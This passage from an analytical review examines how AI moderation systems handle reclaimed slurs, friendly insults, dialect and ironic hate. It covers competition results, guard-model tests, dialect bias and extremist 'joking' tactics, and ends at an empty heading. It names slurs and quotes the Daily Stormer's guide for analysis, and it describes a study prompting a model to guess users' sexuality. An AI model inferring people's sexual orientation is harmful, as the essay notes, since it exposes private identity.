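MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, tested newer systems on far more posts. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes its 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English, each containing a word related to LGBTQ+ people. The organisers recruited 165 native speakers and assigned five to each post, trying to balance the groups by gender and by whether people identified as LGBTQ+. The annotators said whether the post used the word in a reclaimed way, and the majority answer became the label. Nineteen teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers scored the systems on the rest.

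| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotators' agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro-F1 from text alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' baseline, a small tuned model | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Always answering "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes a system that came fifth in English with a macro-F1 of 0.62, the average of its F1 scores on reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts. This makes the result look better than it is, because a system that never recognized a reclaimed slur would still score 0.48. On reclaimed posts alone, the system's F1 was 0.31. By the paper's figures, it labelled 64 of the 685 test posts as reclaimed, was right about 19 of them, and missed another 40 reclaimed posts.

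The languages rank in the same order by best score, annotator agreement and number of reclaimed examples. So the competition can't show whether reclaimed slurs are harder to recognize in English or the English data was just smaller and noisier.

MultiPRIDE's "not reclaimed" category also includes posts that are neutral rather than hateful, such as an Italian one that defends trans people as human beings and not an ideology. A moderator who deleted everything labelled "not reclaimed" would delete that post too, even if the system labelled every post correctly. The scores measure how well systems recognize reclamation, which is only part of what a moderator needs to know.

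### Italian words that gave the answer away

The organisers searched for posts using a list of words, including neutral ones such as "trans". In the Italian test set, "trans" appeared in 451 posts labelled "not reclaimed" and only 5 labelled "reclaimed". Classifying every post that contained the word as "not reclaimed" and every other post as "reclaimed" would have scored a macro-F1 of about 0.76.

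Other words were just as clear a sign of reclaimed use. "Frocio" is roughly the Italian f-slur, and "forcio", "forci" and "forcia" are respellings with two letters swapped. Every test post with one of these respellings was reclaimed. The ordinary masculine forms, "frocio" and "froci", were much less informative, appearing in 43 reclaimed posts and 105 others. The feminine forms appeared in 12 reclaimed posts and 3 others, perhaps because "frocia" grew out of usage that was already reclaimed.

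Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, came second in Italian using vocabulary alone, scoring 0.896 to the winner's 0.898. Their system passed counts of words and short runs of letters to a logistic regression, with no neural network. They also prompted two small general models, Qwen 1.5B and 7B, without further training. These scored 0.17 and 0.43 on the team's own validation posts. The smaller model labeled all but two of 218 posts as reclaimed, the opposite of what GPT-3.5 did with QueerReclaimLex.

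The word-counting system made most of its mistakes on posts that couldn't be understood from vocabulary alone. Of the 20 misclassified posts that Crescenzi and colleagues examined, five were angry or ironic, five quoted someone else's slur to criticize or parody it, and four depended on earlier messages. The system also missed plain self-description, such as "frocia lo sono pure io" ("I'm one too").

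The selection of posts probably also made the task easier. After the first search, the organisers narrowed the collection using words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which favours posts where the reclaimed use is obvious. Posts in which two friends call each other "frocio" while arguing about dinner would rarely have been included. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that systems may have learned these surface cues rather than how to recognise what the author intended. A score of 0.90 on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a system could interpret slurs correctly in a private Italian group chat.

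### Why a large language model won only in English

A system built around Claude won the English task, and systems that didn't use a large language model as their classifier won the other tasks. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez et al., 2026) describes how the Claude system worked. For each post, it looked up any slurs in a hand-built list of terms that communities have reclaimed, counted supportive and hostile words, and retrieved the three most similar labelled posts from the training data. All of this went into a prompt that defined reclaimed use, and Claude returned a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

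The organisers and the team call the model Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the model identifier Alcántara and colleagues give is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, so the result may not come from the newer model.

Only four teams built their systems mainly around a generative language model, and only this team used a commercial one. Its system scored 0.79 in Italian, 0.71 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. It won in English, its weakest language, because the competing systems scored even lower.

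The most likely reason is that the tuned models had too little to learn from. The English training set had 88 reclaimed posts, compared with 207 in Italian, and English vocabulary was a weaker clue to whether a post was reclaimed. The full form of the f-word appeared in 48 reclaimed posts and 422 others, close to the ratio in the English data overall. A model that saw many such uses in its original training depends less on a small dataset. The organisers also ask whether commercial models still favour English, but one system's results can't answer that.

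The Claude system's win was also very narrow. Judging by the published figures, it found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labelled 45 others as reclaimed. One fewer correct answer would have meant a tie with the runner-up. Its average confidence was 0.89 in English, higher than in either of the languages where it scored better. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers might therefore miss many of its errors.

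### What authors' biographies added

MultiPRIDE tested whether information about the author helps by letting teams use the short biographies from authors' Twitter profiles in Italian and Spanish. Of the 24 systems whose scores can be compared with and without biographies, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. The best Italian score barely changed, from 0.898 to 0.902, while the best Spanish score fell from 0.778 to 0.738.

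Many biographies contained nothing useful. Teams complained of entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which gave no information about the author's relationship to the slur. Most teams joined the biography to the post, so a small model had to learn from a few hundred reclaimed examples which of the extra words mattered. One team had trained its own small model on text without emoji and then found that about a third of the biographies contained characters the model handled poorly.

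The posts often contained better evidence of the writer's identity than the biographies did. In one of the organisers' examples, an Italian writer says that these are their Pride months as a disabled person and a "frocia". Their biography, which mentions only that circumstances aren't favourable, adds nothing to this.

An author's being gay also doesn't show that a particular post is reclaimed. Gay and transgender people write plenty of ordinary posts about their rights, and MultiPRIDE labels these "not reclaimed". A system that learned to connect LGBTQ+ authors with reclamation would mislabel many of them. This problem is partly specific to the dataset. If the task had been to detect hateful posts, biographies might have helped more, since an author's identity is some evidence against contempt even in a neutral post.

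### The cost of guessing who is gay

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer the writer's identity directly. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 each user's post and biography and asked whether the user belonged to the LGBT community. The prompt told the model to consider the user's writing style and any other relevant factor. The model answered yes for about 40% of the posts in both Italian and Spanish, although only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones used reclaimed language.

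They used these answers to train a small model to recognize signs of LGBTQ+ affiliation, then combined it with another that looked for reclaimed language. A learned gate set how much weight each model got for each post. The combined system did no better than an ordinary tuned model. On the team's development data, it scored 0.88 in Italian against 0.90 for the simpler model, and 0.64 in Spanish against 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant.

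In one of its serious errors, the model labelled an Italian tweet as reclaimed use although the author cursed gay people and hoped that the coronavirus would clean them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest that signals about the author may have outweighed plainly hostile words. If so, adding information about an author's identity can lead a model to miss abusive posts as well as help it avoid flagging harmless ones.

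Tedeschini and Fasulo recognize the privacy risk. They describe the guesses as a rough training signal and don't report results for individual users. On their project page, they say they don't endorse using the system to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. Those are sensible limits for a research project. But their prompt has the model guess whether each user is LGBTQ+, and a company that used such a system would have to make the same guess about everyone whose posts it checked.

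Suppose Al is gay and has told only Bob, the recipient of his message about Tom. If his employer's moderation system classifies Al as straight, it flags the message as abuse. If it infers that he is gay, his employer's software holds an inference about his sexuality that he never agreed to share. Where being gay is dangerous, that record could harm him far more than having a message deleted.

The guesses are also likely to be unfair. A system that relies on writing style will work best for people who write like the gay people represented in its training data. People who keep their identity private lose the exemption, and a hostile outsider can get it by putting a rainbow flag in a profile. Nobody checked DeepSeek's guesses against how the users identify themselves, so there is no way to tell who was misclassified.

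An operator can avoid some of this by relying only on what people choose to disclose in the conversation. It can also check whether the decision would be the same for either kind of author. If so, it doesn't need to guess which kind is writing. The second approach has limited reach, though. In QueerReclaimLex, annotators' judgments for the two kinds of author matched on at most about a third of the posts.

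### Testing models that companies might actually use

MultiPRIDE mostly tested systems that teams had trained for the task. Companies are more likely to use an existing general model or guard model, some of which take a policy written in plain language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, four guard models and Perspective API, a widely used older service that scores comments for toxicity and is being retired. The test used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, from the corpus that Chance and colleagues built with members of the communities concerned.

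The nine systems don't answer the same question, so the researchers had to convert their outputs into "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

| System | What it returned | What counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B | A label and a written reason | The label "derogatory" |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Scores for hate and harassment; in this study, also a label and a reason | The label "derogatory" |
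| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm | "Unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma 9B | The probability that a text breaks a written policy | A probability above 0.5 |
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | "Harmful" |
| Perspective API | A score for attacks on identity | A score above a threshold of 0.7 |

These conversions can make a reasonable answer look wrong. If a post uses a reclaimed slur and also contains a threat, "unsafe" is the correct label for the post but is counted as an error about the slur. This probably explains few of Llama Guard 3's errors, because the reason listed in its output for flagging a post was nearly always hate. The listed reasons were much the same for posts with reclaimed slurs as for derogatory posts.

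How Chance and Chang treated the human labels may matter more. Annotators labeled each use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But some posts in the corpus use the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and some use the b-word for a dog. If annotators answered "neither" for a post about smoking, a guard model that correctly let it through would be marked wrong. The corpus also includes annotators' direct answers on whether each use was derogatory, but the researchers didn't use them as the reference.

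Every system agreed poorly with the human labels, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. For the n-word, Llama 3.1 had the highest kappa, at 0.04, and almost every other system did worse than chance. The human annotators themselves often disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed, and for the n-word they agreed no better than chance.

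About 59% of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only when the prompt included definitions.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every other post, so its F1 for recognizing reclaimed use was zero. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not tweets. The result is a good reason not to use WildGuard to moderate a forum, but it is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job.

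Moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, while GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 were nearly tied. Errors also went in both directions. Omni-Moderation gave high hate or harassment scores to many reclaimed posts, but near-zero hate scores to many derogatory posts containing the b-word.

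Two features of the test limit what it shows about moderation today. The language models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Also, 141 of the 300 posts came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech detector. Those posts are probably harder to interpret than most that moderators see, and they have no real author whose identity or intention could settle their meaning.

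### What changed when prompts included definitions

An obvious remedy is to tell the model what a reclaimed slur is. Chance and Chang compared two prompts for classifying slurs as reclaimed or derogatory. The first didn't explain either term. The second defined both, described eight contexts such as quotation and sarcasm, and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets.

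That last instruction complicates the comparison. The annotators had labelled the posts on the same assumption, so under the first prompt the models weren't doing quite the same task as the annotators. Any improvement under the second prompt could come from specifying who the author was, from the definitions, or from both. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a third prompt that stated the author's identity but gave no definitions.

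The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Gemma 2 benefited most consistently, since most of its label changes were corrections for each of the three slurs. When Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed a label, they usually made it wrong.

Results were also mixed when the models had to identify which of the eight contexts applied. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.40 and Gemma 2's from 0.25 to 0.41. WildLlama's fell from 0.28 to 0.05 because it started putting every post into one of only three categories.

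The explanations changed more consistently than the decisions. Without definitions in the prompt, the models explained reclaimed uses differently for each slur. They described the b-word as playful or affectionate and connected the f-word with LGBTQ identity and relationships. With definitions, their explanations for all three slurs relied on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", words taken from the prompt. However, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also began to mention Black people when explaining reclaimed uses of the n-word.

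"Reclamatory", a word found only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in the models' explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the models were repeating the definitions without using them to distinguish reclamatory from derogatory uses. That may be right, but their method counts words and can't detect negation, so the count would look the same if a model had applied the definition properly and written "this is not reclamatory".

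Definitions might change explanations more than decisions for a simpler reason. The model can use a definition to learn what to look for, but it still has to judge whether that thing is present. If reclaimed use means an expression of camaraderie, the model has to infer whether Al feels any camaraderie towards Tom, which isn't clear from his sentence. The model can write that Al is expressing solidarity with another gay man, or that Al has a low opinion of Tom, and either explanation will fit the definitions.

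The results for Omni-Moderation need particular caution. OpenAI's moderation system returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment, but Chance and Chang also report labels and written explanations from it, which they attribute to an "integrated configuration" that they don't explain. They also say that Omni-Moderation and GPT-4o share a base model, and the two responded to the longer prompt in similar ways. Until it is clear what produced the labels and explanations, the improvement is weak evidence that giving OpenAI's moderation service definitions could make it more accurate.

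ShieldGemma improved the most, and the reason is easier to see. It doesn't write explanations, so the researchers added a statement to its hate-speech policy saying reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

The new policy lowered ShieldGemma's probabilities for reclaimed and derogatory uses of the n-word by almost the same amount, 0.15 and 0.13. If a friendly post and a hateful one both started at 0.56, both would fall below 0.5 and ShieldGemma would stop flagging them. F1 for reclaimed posts can still rise, because most posts in the test were reclaimed and the original policy flagged too many of them. Calling every post reclaimed would have given an F1 of about 0.74, higher than ShieldGemma's improved score.

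For the b-word, the new policy lowered the probabilities of derogatory posts slightly more than those of reclaimed ones. The overall averages imply that it separated the two uses better for the f-word. But for the n-word, an operator could have got much the same result by keeping the old policy and raising the threshold for flagging a post from 0.5 to about 0.64.

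## How banter and dialect are mistaken for hostility

Most insults contain no slur, and friends trade those too. Some communities have made a game of trading insults, with an audience and rules that outsiders often don't know. A model that recognizes the insult but not the game will mistake affection for abuse. The writer's dialect, a swear word or even the word "you" can lead it to make the same mistake with text that insults no one.

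### Insult as a game

In the dozens, which Black Americans also call sounding, snapping or joning, two people trade insults, often about each other's mothers, while a crowd cheers the better line. *Playing the Dozens* (Kohan, 2023) collects very different memories of it. Warren Sapp, a former football player, remembers it as something he and his friends did for fun. The activist H. Rap Brown called it "a mean game" whose aim was to make the other person cry or start a fight.

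In his 1972 rules for the dozens, a game of ritual insults, the linguist William Labov separated play from hostility by whether an insult could be true. A ritual insult is too absurd to believe, so the natural answer is another insult. A personal insult might be true, so the target denies it and the game ends. The linguist Geneva Smitherman also lists as a rule that insults in the dozens must not be literally true. But Kochman (1983), in *The boundary between play and nonplay in black verbal dueling*, argued that Labov had put the boundary in the wrong place, because personal insults are part of the game and people make accusations and denials in play as well as in earnest.

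One of Kohan's stories supports Kochman. During a 1998 playoff game, the quarterback Brett Favre asked Sapp how much he weighed and promised to outrun his "big ass". Sapp weighed 307 pounds, so the insult was accurate, but he enjoyed it, and the two kept up the exchange nearly every time they played each other. Sapp calls this the dozens and doesn't think of it as trash talk.

Drag performers have a similar practice called reading, which *Haute couture?* (2023) defines as aiming witty and often cutthroat mock insults at fellow queens. One example, from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race*, is "Haute couture? More like haute glue!" McKinnon (2017), in *The use of 'reading' as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, studied the backstage talk of four drag queens. Insiders valued the remarks because they build a thick skin for a hostile world. Languaged Life's *Reading is Fundamental*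 adds that truthfulness matters here, because an absurd insult would be poor practice for a real one.

Players of online games trash-talk, often with teammates they have just met. "You're useless" can be a greeting between old friends or an attack on a stranger. Both may look the same in the chat log, so a reader has to rely on what happens around the insult.

| Sign | Suggests | How it can mislead |
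|---|---|---|
| Both people trade insults | Play | People in a real quarrel do this too |
| The insults are wildly exaggerated | Play | Bullies exaggerate as well |
| They keep cooperating, for example by starting another match | Play | Someone may stay because leaving would cost them a job or a team |
| Only one person does the insulting | Breakdown | The other may be answering by voice |
| Someone asks for it to stop | Breakdown | "Stop, I'm dying" may be laughter |
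| The insult is true and hits a weak point | Breakdown | Reads do this on purpose |

A sincere request to stop should count for the most, because a friend who was only playing loses little by stopping.

In *You're too thick to change the station*, Bączkowska (2021) classifies replies to insults on Twitter, assuming that words count as an insult mainly if the target finds them offensive. The target may show offense by replying or by staying silent, though silence can also mean that the target never saw the message. In *The Art of Dueling with Words*, Pagliai (2009) found that the insults in verbal duels around the world don't by themselves show whether a speaker means to hurt. Pagliai also separates insults from obscenity, which needs no target and can bring people closer together.

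### How a classifier learns to penalize a dialect

A toxicity classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, using whatever features help predict the labels. Suppose annotators who don't speak a dialect wrongly mark 30% of harmless posts containing "ain't" as offensive, but only 10% of harmless posts without it. The classifier will match their labels better if it raises the score of every post with "ain't". Testing it on more posts labelled by the same people won't expose the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

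Even accurate labels can lead a classifier to mistake harmless posts for hostility. If most of the training posts that contain "gay" are abusive, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

The 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts the early evidence on African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets reproduced the bias and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators labelled fewer African American English tweets offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found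 racial bias in all five.

Annotators' beliefs also affect how they label toxicity. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would flag Black speakers too often and miss abuse directed at them.

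In a 2021 study, Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues used Perspective API to score drag queens' tweets, and it rated many of the queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Perspective scored each tweet by itself, so it couldn't distinguish a playful insult between friends from an attack.

Classifiers of this kind are still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one of them, toxic-bert, scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". A ratio can be large even when both scores are close to zero, so these figures don't show how many more posts a moderator would remove.

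### Dialect bias in large language models

The 2019 studies compared different tweets in each dialect, so part of the gap could have come from what people were writing about. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoided this by using 20 short messages, each written in both African American English and standard American English with the same content. It asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each version was toxic and whether it was angry.

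Eighteen of the 19 models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 called them angry more often, by an average of 15 points, but the gap was statistically significant for only nine. Every model judged the same 20 messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Törnberg added dialect features systematically from a list, which may have made the messages less natural than what a person would write. Still, the content was identical, so the models must have been responding to the style.

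*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rating the writers of tweets for calmness, on a scale from one to five, gave 912 more fours for tweets in standard American English than for tweets in African American English.

Some of the bias might come from *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them. All 17 scored answers lower after software translated them into African American English. The reward models also agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the translated text.

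But the results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts written entirely by people. Six reward models scored African American English lower, nine scored it higher, and two showed no clear difference. The translation software may explain part of the discrepancy, since speakers of the dialect had rated some of its output as only moderately natural. Mire and colleagues also note that most of the human-written texts were social media posts, which reward models aren't built to score.

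*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found no uniform penalty either. Ten newer reward models scored reasoning problems whose wording differed only in dialect. On average, standard American English scored higher on algorithm problems and African American English scored higher on logic and planning problems, but the differences were small. Dialect therefore affects reward models' scores, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that African American English scores lower. Neither study tested whether these scores make a finished model more likely to call a message toxic.

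### What happens when a comment says "you"

The dozens, reads and trash talk are usually aimed at someone present. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that language models treat addressing someone as a sign of toxicity even when the comment is harmless.

The researchers used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each already rated by several people, usually four. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word like "your", and 51% of those that contained four or more. For a single human rater, judged against the others, the figures were 6% and 10%. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a smaller sample, and for five open models when the researchers limited each to flagging as many comments as the raters did.

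Because comments that say "you" might be ruder, Yue and Vance tested the same comments with only the pronouns changed. Haiku had flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but passed it when "they" replaced "you". The table shows how often the models flagged comments that fewer than one in five raters had called toxic.

| Change | Position in thread | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
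|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | First comment | 22.7% to 19.9% | 21.9% to 18.1% |
| "You" to "they" | Two or more replies down | 28.4% to 19.5% | 33.6% to 21.9% |
| "They" to "you" | First comment | 17.0% to 22.1% | 17.6% to 23.6% |
| "They" to "you" | Two or more replies down | 9.8% to 14.6% | 13.8% to 20.1% |

The pronoun therefore causes some of the flags. However, changing it can also change who is being insulted. None of the raters called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku flagged it, but passed it when "they" replaced "you". Many people would consider the original ruder because it insults the person reading it, so the different result isn't obviously a mistake. That objection doesn't apply to the recommended article.

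Changing the pronouns doesn't solve the problem either. When Yue and Vance changed them throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments, the share of harmless comments that Haiku wrongly flagged fell only from 18.8% to 15.8%. The share of toxic comments it caught also fell, from 65.0% to 60.7%.

The bias could lead an operator relying on Haiku to conclude that a discussion was turning hostile when people had only started talking to one another. Among the harmless comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. Changing the pronouns removed about two-thirds of this false rise.

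Haiku also over-flagged messages containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, by 3 to 8 percentage points when the prompt asked about the kind of abuse each dataset's annotators had looked for. It didn't do so overall in dialogues between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party anyway. None of these datasets was chosen for its banter, so how much the bias affects friendly insults is still unknown.

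### Swearing and game chat

A swear word can have the same effect as "you". *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test hate-speech detectors. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen 3. The researchers removed swear words from some sentences and added them to others.

Hiding the swear word in harmless sentences like "The fucking train is late again" made the models much more accurate, often close to perfect. Adding a swear word to the end of a clean, harmless sentence made them much less accurate, especially the larger models. The models also did poorly on hateful sentences that contained no swearing, such as "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve". A moderation system that relies on swearing as a cue will therefore flag harmless complaints and miss hateful posts that contain no swearing.

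Asking the models to reason first made them less accurate on harmless sentences that contained swearing, perhaps partly because the prompt told them to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful. Llama Guard 3, the guard model in the test, did better on these sentences than the general models. But it did no better than Llama 3.1 on reclaimed slurs, so ignoring a swear word seems to be easier than recognizing friendly use of a slur.

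Jia (2026) says in *In-game Toxic Detection* that general language models read game chat poorly mainly because it combines swearing with very short messages and jargon. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used Phi-4, a mid-sized Microsoft model, to label about 20 million messages that viewers wrote while watching people play. Phi-4 received each message with the preceding ten seconds of chat, and it labeled 2.4% of the messages toxic.

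Three game researchers checked 100 of the messages. Their agreement with Phi-4 (average kappa 0.53) was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.55). They disagreed with it more about what kind of toxicity a message contained. In 30.6% of those disagreements, Phi-4 labelled the message as bullying and the researcher labelled it as swearing. This error would be expected from a model that treats any rude word as an attack, although the check covered only 50 messages that were supposed to be toxic.

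Some of Phi-4's labels can't be checked. For example, it labeled a message as racial discrimination when the writer had used the "-a" form of the n-word to complain, with a laugh, that someone was flooding the chat. If the writer was Black, this may have been ordinary in-group use, but a Twitch username seldom shows the writer's race.

The share of messages that Phi-4 labelled toxic ranged from 0.7% for Minecraft to 4.0% for Red Dead Redemption 2. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that each game has its own norms. If so, some of the difference may come from Phi-4 applying one standard to communities that talk differently, but their figures don't show how much.

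### Whether context corrects the mistake

People judge replies more leniently when they can see the comments being answered. In a set of 9,903 replies from the same news sites, one group of raters saw only the replies and called 7.2% of them toxic. Another group also saw those comments and called 1.2% of the replies toxic.

Yue and Vance also let Haiku see the comment being answered, and its bias got worse. Among replies, its false rise in toxicity grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. With that context, changing the pronouns in both comments removed only about a quarter of the false rise in exchanges that addressed someone, so Haiku was apparently reacting to something about the back-and-forth as well as to the word "you".

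Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the false rise, and letting it reason at length increased it more. Giving it eight labelled examples also made the false rise worse, but slightly improved its agreement with the raters, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, so an operator who checked only overall agreement would have adopted the examples.

The earlier comment also affected which toxic replies the models caught. Without it, Haiku caught 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of those to civil ones. With it, Haiku caught slightly more toxic replies overall, but it now caught a smaller share of those to toxic comments (69%) than of those to civil ones (73%). Qwen 2.5 7B, also shown the earlier comment, had a wider gap, at 17% and 27%. Treating a returned insult as less serious than an unprovoked one makes sense for banter, but people had judged these replies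 toxic, so a model that does this may also miss hostile replies in a real fight.

There is much less evidence on community norms. Annotators in Sap's 2019 study judged tweets more leniently when they knew the likely dialect, which suggests that knowledge of a community helps people. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) proposes retrieving examples of game chat and adding them to the prompt before the new message. This could teach a model that "you're useless" is common between teammates, but the paper presents better accuracy only as a possible benefit. Fuchs and colleagues didn't give Phi-4 any description of a game's norms.

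A written norm would also have to be precise. "Players here insult each other for fun" would excuse regulars who trade insults, but it would also excuse them when they all insult a newcomer who has asked them to stop. Adding an exemption for reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy had a similar effect for posts containing the n-word, lowering the scores of friendly and hateful posts by almost the same amount. A more useful norm would describe who in the group takes part, whether they insult each other back and how someone opts out. It would also make it harder for an abuser to claim afterwards that everyone was joking.

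Applying such a norm requires seeing how people replied to the message. Yue and Vance gave models the preceding comment, and Fuchs and colleagues gave Phi-4 the preceding ten seconds, but neither supplied the reply. If Favre's remark about Sapp's weight had been a chat message, Sapp's answer would have been the best evidence that it was welcome. A system that filters live chat often has to decide before the reply arrives, while one that summarizes a finished conversation can read it.

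## How joking is used to cover hatred

Friends who trade insults usually don't mean them, but some people mean what they say and phrase it as a joke so they can deny it later. In April 2021, a viewer asked Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist with a livestreamed show, how to "punish" his wife. According to WBEZ's *How extremists weaponize irony to spread hate* (2021), Fuentes told the man to hit her in the face, kept talking about it for minutes, mimed a punch and then said he was kidding.

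A speaker can keep hatred deniable by expressing it as a joke. Listeners who already agree take it seriously, or at least enjoy hearing somebody say it. When anyone else objects, the speaker says the objector missed the joke. The objector then has to prove what the speaker was thinking, and looks humourless for trying. Jared Holt, who studies domestic extremism, says that many far-right hosts tell their audiences to laugh at people who call them racist.

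In a 2020 video, Fuentes said that irony gives "a lot of cover and plausible deniability for our views", and he named Holocaust denial as a subject that needs it. After he questioned the Holocaust's death toll in one rant, he told *The Washington Post* that the rant was a "lampoon".

People used jokes to cover hatred long before the internet. After the American Civil War, newspaper editors who supported the Ku Klux Klan joked about its attacks, and a Georgia congressman testified that "mischievous boys" sometimes dressed up to frighten Black people for fun. The historian Elaine Frantz says that the joking worked as cover until newspapers and government investigators published what Black witnesses had seen. Their testimony showed what the attacks were, so no one had to work out what the editors really found funny.

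### The Daily Stormer's style guide

People who use jokes as cover rarely say so in writing, but the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin, did in a 17-page guide for its writers. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* published the whole guide in 2017. The Daily Stormer's system administrator had been sharing it in a chat channel to recruit paid writers.

The guide says the site aims to spread "nationalism and anti-Semitism to the masses". It asks for a light tone because most people dislike "vitriolic, raging, nonironic hatred" (quoted at length in Salon, 2017). It says outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not." It then calls the irony "obviously a ploy" and adds, using a slur for Jews, that the writer really does want to gas them.

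Humour also brings in readers. The guide says people will come out of curiosity or for the "naughty humor" and absorb the message through repetition. It compares the humour to the cherry flavour in children's medicine. SPLC's *Andrew Anglin* also records Anglin's remark that his site is "mainly designed to target children". Jokes that don't hide the racism can still help recruit readers by making it more pleasant to read.

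The guide is unusually good evidence of what the Daily Stormer's writers intended. HuffPost warns readers that people who joke this way "always, always" mean it, but the guide isn't enough to establish that. Joking can hide hatred partly because many people make such jokes without believing them. A fifteen-year-old who reposts a Daily Stormer meme may never have heard of the site.

### Three speakers, one message

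Suppose three people each type "I love Hitler" into a group chat. One is mocking people who admire Hitler, another wants to shock friends and has no opinion about Hitler beyond knowing that people aren't supposed to praise him, and the third means it.

| Speaker | Whom or what the joke mocks | What the speaker thinks of the group Hitler murdered |
|---|---|---|
| Satirist of bigots | Bigots | Contempt for Jews is wrong or ridiculous |
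| Shock humorist | The rule against saying such things | Often nothing in particular |
| Sincere bigot | People who object | Jews deserve contempt |

The pretense account of irony holds that a satirist pretends to be a bigot. A sincere bigot pretends to be doing the same, so their words can be identical. A reader who knows the speaker can often tell the two apart, but a stranger or a model with only one line of text can't.

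The wording of many disparaging jokes doesn't show whether the speaker is a member of the targeted group or someone who hates it. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes 737 jokes that stereotype a group. Three reviewers agreed that none of these jokes presupposed a particular speaker or listener.

Someone who starts out repeating Holocaust jokes for shock value may come to believe what the jokes imply, a shift the Daily Stormer's guide is meant to encourage. The jokes may stay the same even as the person's beliefs change.

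### The Young Republicans' chat

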